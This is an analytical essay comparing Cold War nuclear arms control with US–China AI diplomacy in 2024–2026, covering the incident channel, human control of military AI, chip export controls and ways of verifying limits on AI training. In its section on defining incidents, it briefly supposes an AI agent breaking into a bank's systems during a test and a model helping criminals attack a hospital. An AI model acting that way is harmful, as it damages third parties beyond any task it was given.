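New START took longer to collapse. Like the INF Treaty, it gave each side the right to inspect the other's bases, but the two governments stopped the visits in 2020 because of Covid and never resumed them. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to the Daily Journal, he said he could not let Americans inspect Russian nuclear sites while NATO was openly seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's limits, but the United States could no longer send inspectors to check. It could count silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads on a missile.

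The Americans offered new talks that September. Lavrov turned them down in January 2024, saying American policy was undermining Russia's security, according to Defense One's *Russia rejects US proposal for negotiations on nuclear arms control* (2024). This link was broader than the Soviet package, which had covered only weapons. Gorbachev could undo the package by giving up a bargaining position, but Lavrov was asking Washington to change its policy on a war.

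China and the United States held one meeting on nuclear arms control, in November 2023. Beijing declined to hold another, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

Putin later offered to keep to New START's central limits after the treaty expired, to allow time for a new agreement. Trump declined and did not try to negotiate a successor, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, wanted a new era of arms control that included China. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in more than half a century (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026).

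### Whether the statement was empty

Critics can point out that the five governments changed little. SIPRI argued in early 2022 that leaders who really believed a nuclear war must never be fought should promise not to start one. Only China had such a policy then, and none of the other four has adopted one since. In November 2024, Putin approved a doctrine that widened the circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons.

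The case for the statement was always more modest. *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement* (2022) called it a foundation for efforts to reduce nuclear risk and said leaders now had to instruct their governments to act. Andrey Baklitskiy, a consultant to the PIR Center, accepted that it was banal for the five powers to call nuclear war bad, but thought people should start worrying "when they can't even say it".

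After Russia invaded Ukraine, defenders of the January statement could also argue that Russia had signed a standard to which others could hold it. The United States, Britain and France did so when the delayed NPT conference met in August 2022, calling on Russia to return to the statement's principles in words and deeds. In November, Biden and Xi met in Bali and, according to the White House, reaffirmed that a nuclear war can never be won and should never be fought, and opposed any use or threat of nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Xi's objection probably influenced Moscow more than anything a NATO government could say, because Russia depended heavily on Chinese trade.

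It is much harder to show that the standard restrained Putin. China had opposed the first use of nuclear weapons since 1964 and might well have objected even without the P5 text. Washington had also privately warned Moscow about the consequences of using a nuclear weapon, a warning that did not rest on any joint declaration.

The wording also made it a weak standard, because a government can threaten its neighbours for years and still claim to be honouring it. The five had agreed that nuclear weapons should deter aggression, and Putin presented his threats as deterrence, meant to keep NATO out. He even sent the August conference a message repeating that nobody could win a nuclear war.

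### Talks in late 2026

Officials from the five still meet occasionally in the "P5 process", which began in 2010. France, which chairs it, said in April 2026 that it would urge the others to discuss the test ban treaty, a future "security framework" and a halt to producing material for nuclear weapons. They met in New York in the week of 5 October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), and none has publicly described the results.

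American and Chinese officials have also been talking quietly about nuclear testing. The United States accuses China of setting off a nuclear explosion equivalent to ten tons of TNT in June 2020. That is tiny for a nuclear weapon, but it would still breach the test ban treaty if it happened. In October CNN reported that the Trump administration had discussed reciprocal visits to test sites and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied making the proposal. Two days after the report, an American official repeated the accusation at a public UN event, in a presentation that several diplomats called "confrontational".

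Trump, Xi and Putin then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They reaffirmed the formula in a one-page declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The formula is in the last of the declaration's four points, after UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. The leaders promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation, but did not name a weapon, a date or a way to verify compliance. They left out the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, which all three countries had endorsed in 2022. Putin acknowledged afterwards that they had set no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

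The main obstacle to a three-way treaty is that the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads, about eight times as many as China. An equal limit for all three would either allow China an enormous build-up or require the other two to scrap nearly nine-tenths of their weapons. China has therefore refused to negotiate until they make deep cuts. Xi did not repeat that condition in his remarks at Shenzhen, which may be significant. But Trump told Fox News the same morning that China had responded to his requests by asking whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" to do.

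The next day Ryabkov, still Russia's deputy foreign minister, said the summit might become a starting point, but he saw no grounds for expecting negotiations soon, either between Russia and the United States or among all three (Lenta.ru, *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению*, 2026).

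## What American and Chinese leaders have agreed about AI, 2024–2026

None of the four points in the Shenzhen declaration concerns AI. Trump and Xi discussed AI in a separate meeting that day, as they had at their summits in Beijing in May and in Washington in September. The two governments have discussed it since 2024. Their first substantive understanding, between Biden and Xi, was about nuclear weapons.

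### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Beijing's account made the same point, but the two leaders issued no joint document.

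Short warning times, already a worry in the 1980s, give a government a reason to let software detect an attack and order retaliation. But that would remove the person who might recognise a false alarm.

The promise required little change from either side. The United States had adopted the same policy for its own forces in 2022, and China had given no sign of wanting to automate a launch. The promise covers only the final decision. An AI system could still analyse the satellite data, estimate the odds that an attack was real and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to accept or reject it. Nobody outside the command bunker could tell how much the president had relied on the AI system.

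Officials had met in Geneva six months earlier for the first government talks on AI, which focused on its military uses. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch. Washington sent technical experts, led by officials from the White House and the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Beijing treated the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had once used climate talks, while Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. The talks produced no agreement.

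*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the official AI talks planned for September 2026 as the first of Trump's second term, so the two governments held no official talks devoted to AI in 2025.

### The trade negotiators take over

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced afterwards that the two countries would hold talks on AI, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed this on 19 May, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* (2026). According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the leaders "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments on this issue", but the article gives no date or agenda for it.

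The officials who ran the 2024 talks were mostly diplomats and security specialists, but this time trade negotiators were in charge. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the trade teams took over because they had been meeting often and had a channel that worked. The analysis also predicted that the AI talks would drift towards trade questions such as export controls.

Export controls are the most contentious of these questions. Companies need large numbers of advanced chips to train and run AI models, and since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the best chips and the machines that make them. Fudan University describes how closely people watched for a change in these controls before the May summit. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, joined the delegation late, boarding the president's plane during a refuelling stop in Alaska, and this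 set off speculation.

Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and his trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York on 20 September. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of any AI incident serious enough to count as a national security event. He presented this as a means of communication rather than anything like a treaty, and said it was very important for the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency".

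Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing had wanted to reopen that subject more consistently than any other, but it did not publicly make an AI deal depend on it, unlike Moscow, which had made a deal depend on its package. Li called the talks "not bad". The official Chinese summary listed AI among the topics but omitted the American proposal.

On 24 September a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman called the New York session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This is why the texts issued two days later refer to a "next" exchange.

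### The Washington texts

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House released its list of results late on the last evening, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released its own list the next day, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). AI is seventh on the Chinese list.

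The table sets out the main wording, with the American text as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the technology | "SI" | "AI" |
| Dialogue | "established" | "agree on the establishment" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
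| Incidents | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel" | "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel" |

Each government published its own text, but the sentences match so closely that officials must have negotiated them together. "SI" stands for super intelligence, which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, so either Beijing agreed to the new term only for American documents or the White House overstated the agreement. The difference probably has no practical effect, because both names refer to the same dialogue.

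The difference over the date could have mattered more, because a session in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also called the next exchange a "round", which suggests another formal meeting of officials like the one in New York.

The Chinese ministry also said, outside its eight numbered items, that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

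### What counts as an incident

Neither government has defined an AI incident. Commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it or what the two sides would tell each other.

Bessent's phrase in New York, an incident serious enough to be a national security event, comes closest to setting a threshold, but it leaves the judgement to the government that knows about the incident. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese bank's computers during a test. Washington would have to decide whether a private company's mistake was a national security event, and whether to admit to it before Beijing noticed. If a Chinese model helped criminals attack an American hospital, Beijing might call it an ordinary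 crime. If the two governments had different ideas of what counts as an incident, each could keep quiet and believe it was honouring the agreement.

The September texts also do not name an office on either side to send or receive an alert. The treasury secretary and a vice-premier handle the talks, but they are unlikely to take an alert at night, and assessing an AI failure requires technical staff. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that the leaders' endorsement would produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies could evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response.

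Officials at the US and Soviet nuclear risk reduction centres of 1987 knew which events to report and to whom. But the two governments took 22 months to agree on those centres, so a lack of detail in the first weeks of the AI channel proves little.

### What the two leaders want from rules

Trump told the UN on 22 September that the United States would encourage the technology and reject any global mechanism to control it. Two days later, hours before the talks with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", apparently meaning that the Department of Justice could deal with any harm under existing law.

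Xi did not repeat this. Speaking beside Trump that day, he said the two countries had a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), which took the remark as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries. According to the Chinese account in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), he proposed in private that they work together to prevent the misuse of AI. He also said they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", which sounds like a complaint about the chip controls.

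According to that account, Trump also said that "AI concerns the future of humanity" and called for more cooperation. Earlier that month, he had dismissed fears of AI as a hoax. He may well have spoken differently to a guest, but the White House had published no record by the next morning, so the quotation relies on Beijing's account.

The two governments also disagree about what their dialogue is for. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). On 28 September, reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo answered that the UN should be the main channel and called talks with Washington one path among others (Xinhua's *China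 is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, went further, calling for the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

Beijing's position sounds more favourable to an agreement but is not very specific. "Human control" could mean a switch that turns a system off, a person who approves each important action, or a party official who decides what a model may write. Xi has not publicly told Trump which he means, or proposed a limit that would bind Chinese companies.

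Bessent's plans were more concrete than either leader's remarks. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing test methods would not require either government to restrict anything, so it was compatible with Trump's wish to leave the technology alone. It could still be useful, because governments that measure dangerous abilities the same way would find it easier to agree on what counts as an incident.

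### Shenzhen and the military understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent, who was there, told the American broadcaster CNBC the next day that they had reached an understanding about military AI, and ranked it among the main achievements of the trip. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described it in two ways:

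- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, or a ship's defences firing at an incoming missile. The second would cover only major operations, and Bessent did not define "major". He also said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", so the narrower version is probably closer to what the leaders discussed.

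Being "involved" is also a weaker requirement than the "control" that Biden and Xi had affirmed in 2024. An officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in a minute is involved in the decision, but the software has made most of it. But the understanding covers conventional forces as well as nuclear weapons, and both countries are equipping those forces with AI. If it holds, it would restrict something they might otherwise want to do.

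China's official report of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says that Xi called for more coordination against the safety risks of AI and for ensuring that it "always remains under human control". It mentions no military operations and no agreement on AI. Xi's general principle is compatible with Bessent's account, but it is his own recommendation and not a joint promise. At the end of November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

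The evidence for the understanding is a television interview with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent had no obvious reason to invent it, and Xi may have agreed orally without wanting to commit the Chinese military in writing. But if a dispute arose, the two governments would have no agreed wording to consult. Reagan and Gorbachev did publish a joint statement in 1985, although its English and Russian versions differed.

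In Shenzhen, the two leaders also stated their general positions on regulation. Trump again rejected global rules and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

### Chip controls continue separately

On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the American commerce department tightened China's access to advanced chips. The new measures extended to data centres in other countries, where Chinese companies can remotely rent chips they cannot buy. Renting them had been a way around the earlier controls, because the chips never entered China.

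After the summit, Bessent said Trump had taken a "very firm line". The best Nvidia chip China could buy, under licence, was still the H200, a second-tier model. Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to build their own chips, and Bessent thought they were probably many years behind.

Washington therefore kept chips out of the AI talks in September and restricted them further in November. Beijing still came to both summits and wanted the dialogue, which is some evidence that the two subjects can proceed separately. But Beijing may be saving its objections until Washington wants something more than a phone line.

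Bessent saw no conflict between the military understanding and the competition. He argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder how far to share test methods with a government that describes Chinese models this way.

### Whether the November exchange took place

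It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November happened. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that it would "advance" the dialogue. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had already suggested in September that the "next exchange" meant this meeting between the leaders. If so, the two governments kept their promise, since Trump and Xi discussed AI.

If they meant a second round for officials, there is little sign that it took place. Neither Xinhua's report from Shenzhen nor Bessent's published remarks from the following day mention a session of the dialogue. Officials could have met without announcing it, as American and Chinese officials have done on nuclear testing, but that would be odd because both governments had announced the exchange in advance.

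The tests applied to the statements of 1985 and 2022 give the following results for the AI texts.

| Text | Object | Negotiating task | Deadline | Means of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lima, November 2024 | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | None | None | None |
| Washington, September 2026: dialogue | "Risks and benefits" of AI | Exchange views | One more exchange, by or in November | None |
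| Washington, September 2026: channel | AI incidents, undefined | Set up the channel | None | None |
| Shenzhen, November 2026, in Bessent's account | Major military operations | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The September texts are more substantial than the five nuclear powers' 2022 statement, which set no task or date. They still fall well short of the Geneva statement, in which Reagan and Gorbachev named classes of weapons and agreed to negotiate verification. Trump and Xi set a deadline only for a conversation, and they have not named a type of AI system, a level of capability or a quantity of chips that either country would restrict.

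The incident channel is the most practical of these undertakings and the easiest to judge, because observers can check whether the two governments name the offices and agree on what to report.

### Miami in December

Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, they still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the truce in their tariff war. AsiaOne lists no AI business for the meeting. The United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to regulate AI, so a wider statement on rules is unlikely.

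The two sides could still discuss AI between themselves. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an "action plan" for their relationship, which could easily include the incident channel. Xinhua's report does not give a date for the plan or list its contents.

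## Conditions behind the INF Treaty, compared with US–China AI diplomacy

At least eight conditions helped Reagan and Gorbachev get from the Geneva statement to the INF Treaty. Some, such as the negotiations already under way, existed before the two leaders met, while others, such as Moscow's acceptance of inspectors, came later. As of early December 2026, US–China talks on AI meet four of these eight conditions in part and none in full.

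### A negotiating task

When Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva, their negotiators had already spent eight months on a defined job, negotiating cuts to particular missiles. Trump and Xi have given their officials two jobs, exchanging views on AI and setting up a channel for reporting incidents. The second is at least a job they can finish. According to The Straits Times, Bessent also plans to use the dialogue to compare ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". But neither government has publicly asked its officials to negotiate a limit on AI, so this condition is only partly present.

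*Before the first AI crisis*, a 2026 commentary by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy from the Institute for Security and Technology, calls for "a habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. Regular meetings might eventually lead the two governments to agree on a larger task. Shultz and Gromyko agreed on theirs in two days in January 1985, but their governments had already negotiated over the same missiles from 1981 to 1983.

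### Something to count

The INF Treaty limited missiles, which inspectors could count. An AI model is much harder to limit because its files are easy to copy and send abroad. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, rated how easily an outsider can tell civilian from military AI at each stage of production. Algorithms scored "very low", data "low" and computing power "low/medium". Only the military hardware that uses the software scored "high".

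Governments could try to limit what AI models can do, but they would need reliable tests of those capabilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the science of such tests as still in its early stages. Many researchers have therefore focused on chips instead.

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that no country could currently build a plant for the best chips in secret.

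Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten draw on data from Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. More research would probably trace many of the rest, but the two expect about a million to remain unaccounted for. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are. Epoch AI's survey of data centres, which covered only large and visible sites, located 15% of the chips.

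Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones.

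Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 chips is based on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. A determined government might conceal 10,000 chips or even 100,000, though the larger number would be difficult.

How much a hidden site matters depends on what a treaty bans. A common proposal is to limit the number of calculations used to train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set such a limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about eight years to reach the highest limit and three days to reach the lowest. A hidden site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could reach the lowest limit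 in a month.

Better algorithms weaken any such ceiling, because they let developers train equally capable models with fewer calculations. Suppose the number needed falls sixfold each year. A model that took a month to train on 10,000 chips could be trained in a month two years later on only about 280, which would fit in three containers. Negotiators could keep lowering the ceiling, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail first.

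Developers have other ways around a ceiling. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could share one training run. Daley points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that "reasoning" models can gain new abilities without another training run by computing more when they answer a question. The INF negotiators did not have this problem, because an SS-20 had much the same range in 1987 as in 1977.

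This condition is partly present. Governments could count chips, but each year the total would reveal less about what the other side's models can do, and Washington and Beijing have not agreed to count them.

### A proposal with a history

Reagan's zero option had been public for more than five years when Gorbachev accepted it and went further. By then, all the governments involved knew what they stood to lose. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered the other a limit on AI, so neither has a comparable proposal to accept.

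Scher and several other researchers were more specific in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of computing sites with as few as 16 H100 chips. The treaty's technical body could also slow the connections between chips so that they could run finished models but not train large new ones.

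Daley describes a milder agreement, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but could still build whatever they liked. Daley thinks this would appeal to both countries only if neither expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly.

Less than a week after Bessent proposed an incident channel in negotiations, both governments listed it among their results, probably because it required so little of either. A real limit on AI would take longer to agree on, but a government could propose one now without expecting an early answer. Moscow rejected the zero option at first, but the proposal was still available when Gorbachev wanted a deal. An AI proposal would need a way to update its numbers, since a ceiling chosen in 2026 might mean little by 2031.

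### A leader willing to give up more

Gorbachev agreed to destroy 1,000 more missiles than Reagan did, and he kept his top general out of the room when he agreed to give up the SS-23. Trump and Xi may have enough authority to overrule opponents of an AI agreement, but neither has shown much desire to restrict his own country's companies. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Xi has called for human control of AI but has not publicly offered to limit Chinese developers.

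An equal limit would require the United States to give up more than China. Epoch AI attributes only about 1.1 million of the 20.2 million chips to China, so a low shared limit could force American companies to shut machines down while China could still add more. The Soviet Union accepted a similar imbalance in 1987, but only after Gorbachev stopped insisting on equal numbers. American officials see their lead in AI as what they have to protect.

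A freeze at present levels would have the opposite problem, because it would lock in one country's lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals would see AI rules that locked in one country's lead the same way. This condition is absent from US–China AI diplomacy.

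### Chip controls and SDI

Gorbachev cleared the way for the INF Treaty by separating it from SDI in February 1987. American and Chinese negotiators left chip controls out of their AI talks from the start. The dispute over those controls remains unsettled, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* on the day of the November meeting.

The separation is easy to maintain while the two governments are only exchanging views. It would be much harder to maintain in a treaty on computing power, because the treaty would limit chips themselves. Reagan could remove the Pershing IIs from West Germany without revealing anything about SDI. But if China declared how many advanced chips it had and where they were, Washington would learn how well its export controls were working. The list might include smuggled chips, and American officials could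 use it to find the smugglers.

Scher and Thiergart think export controls help verification, because inspectors would need fewer governments to cooperate if fewer countries had the chips. Beijing could reasonably see such a treaty as a way to enforce the American policy it most wants to change. This condition is therefore partly present, and it may hold only for agreements that don't cover chips.

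### Inspectors

At Stockholm in 1986, Moscow agreed to allow foreign inspectors on its territory, before the INF negotiators settled their own inspection rules. US–China AI diplomacy lacks this condition, as neither country has publicly offered to let the other's inspectors into an AI data centre. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has also rejected "a globalist scheme of control" for AI, according to Stan.

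The two governments would not need new technology to begin. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. To find out what the chips were doing, they could use a kind of bookkeeping:

1. The data centre keeps a register of the jobs its chips run.
2. Inspectors choose some of these jobs and rerun parts of them on computers that both governments trust, to see whether the results match.
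3. They add up the chip time the jobs needed and compare it with the time available.
4. The data centre passes if too little time is unaccounted for to allow a banned training run.

This method depends on computers that both sides trust, and nobody has built a suitable set. The same AI program can also give slightly different results each time it runs, which complicates rerunning a job.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) studied how governments could oversee work that uses thousands of chips for months. They described six largely independent ways of checking and found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. But they expect that a determined government could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

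*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes a system in which a large training run could start only after every party had approved it electronically. No prototype exists, and researchers have not yet settled what should happen if one government fails to answer an approval request.

| Method | How it would work | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip counts | Inspectors visit sites and install cameras | Possible now, given access |
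| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff report violations or reveal them under questioning | Possible now, but a loyal staff could keep quiet |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and satellites | In use, with uncertain results |
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own activity | Some features are common, but not secure enough against a hostile state |
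| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips | Needs suitable devices and trusted computers for the analysis |
| Sensors | Meters estimate how much work the chips are doing | Needs better sensors, analysis and protection against tampering |
| Joint approval | Training starts only with every party's electronic signature | No prototype |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents one of the more detailed designs. A device on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would calculate short digital fingerprints of the data going in or out and send only those to inspectors, while the operator kept the data. Inspectors could later pick a fingerprint and require the operator to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. If an operator had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks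 would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

The device would make it hard to send the results of a secret training run out through the cables, though it would not directly stop the run. Someone would still have to check that nobody carried the results out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Agreeing on how to use it could take longer. At Votkinsk, the Americans needed almost 21 months to get their X-ray machine working, even though the treaty allowed it.

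Secrecy would be a bigger problem than it was at Votkinsk, where inspectors stayed outside the factory. Daley notes that a single data centre may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. Inspectors checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its weak points are. Better AI would help them detect cheating, but also extract secrets from the same records. A government that feared this would provide less data, giving the other side more doubts and more reason to demand access.

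Better instruments cannot settle how much doubt about compliance is acceptable. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements, and because of the dispute, that year's treaty did not ban underground tests.

### Private owners

Reagan and Gorbachev could order the destruction of their missiles because their governments owned them. In AI, companies own most of the chips and the leading models, although the Chinese government has more informal power over its companies than the US government does.

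Private ownership is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because governments can bind companies by law. The draft treaty by Scher and his colleagues cites many precedents for continuous official monitoring of private sites. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a privately owned plant in Utah. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, allows international inspectors into private chemical plants.

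Cost is a harder problem. A limit on training AI models could take away much of an AI company's future business, whereas no company lost customers when the United States scrapped its Pershing II missiles. The United States gave up "any time, any place" inspection in 1987 partly to protect private property, and an AI treaty would affect far more of it.

### Cost, allies and the public

Moscow wanted to avoid the cost of a new arms race, and large protests in Western Europe pressured the governments that were to host American missiles. There is less pressure for an AI agreement, and some pressure against one.

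ABC News reported in September that public concern about catastrophic risks from AI had been growing. That month an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would slow development. In his announcement, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. An agreement with China would address that worry, so it could appeal more to American companies if they really want to slow down. This evidence comes only from the United States, but public pressure was also one-sided during the INF talks, since Soviet leaders faced no mass protests.

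The United States and China have a financial reason to keep developing AI, because companies and governments expect it to make them richer. The SS-20 missiles brought in no money. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they see in AI for global competition makes it very hard to take "aggressive action together".

The countries that make chips and chipmaking machines could have some influence, because any system for tracking chips would need the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, much as the INF inspections needed the consent of five NATO countries. Taiwan's involvement would be especially awkward, because Beijing claims the island and would object to treating it as a party to a treaty. None of the three shows much sign of pressing for an agreement. There is therefore some pressure for an agreement,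 mainly from the public and some AI developers.

### What one success can prove

The Geneva statement is famous because a treaty followed it. If the INF talks had failed, few people would now remember the formula or ask whether a similar sentence about AI might help. Hatz's review notes the same weakness in nuclear comparisons generally. Researchers often have a single case and cannot observe what would have happened otherwise.

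Other cases offer limited evidence on whether the Geneva sentence, "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," helped lead to the INF Treaty. The five nuclear powers used the same sentence in 2022 and no treaty followed, so it is not enough on its own. Arms control treaties are also possible without it, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed the partial test ban in 1963 and the ABM Treaty in 1972, before Reagan had used the sentence.

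The eight conditions come from one success, and some may have had little to do with it. Inspectors are not always essential, since the United States and the Soviet Union limited strategic missiles in 1972 without them. State ownership is not always essential either, since the Chemical Weapons Convention covers private industry. But the failure to ban underground tests in 1963 suggests that inspectors matter a great deal when a violation is hard to see from outside, as it would be in a small data centre.

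The case for separating an agreement from the main dispute is stronger. In 1989 Moscow also stopped making a START treaty depend on a deal over missile defence, and it signed START with Washington two years later. But these are only a few cases, and most involve the same two governments.

### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement

The Reagan–Gorbachev talks may be the wrong precedent for an incident channel. The headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. Two Cold War agreements also reduced risks without limiting weapons.

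During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. In 1972, after years of collisions and dangerous manoeuvres by their ships and aircraft, they signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. It prohibited simulated attacks on the other side's ships and provided signals for ships to show their intentions. The two navies also met every year to discuss what had gone wrong.

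Most of the eight conditions matter much less for agreements like these. A hotline needs no inspectors, and neither side has to give up an advantage to install one. The AI channel looks more promising when compared with these agreements than with the INF Treaty.

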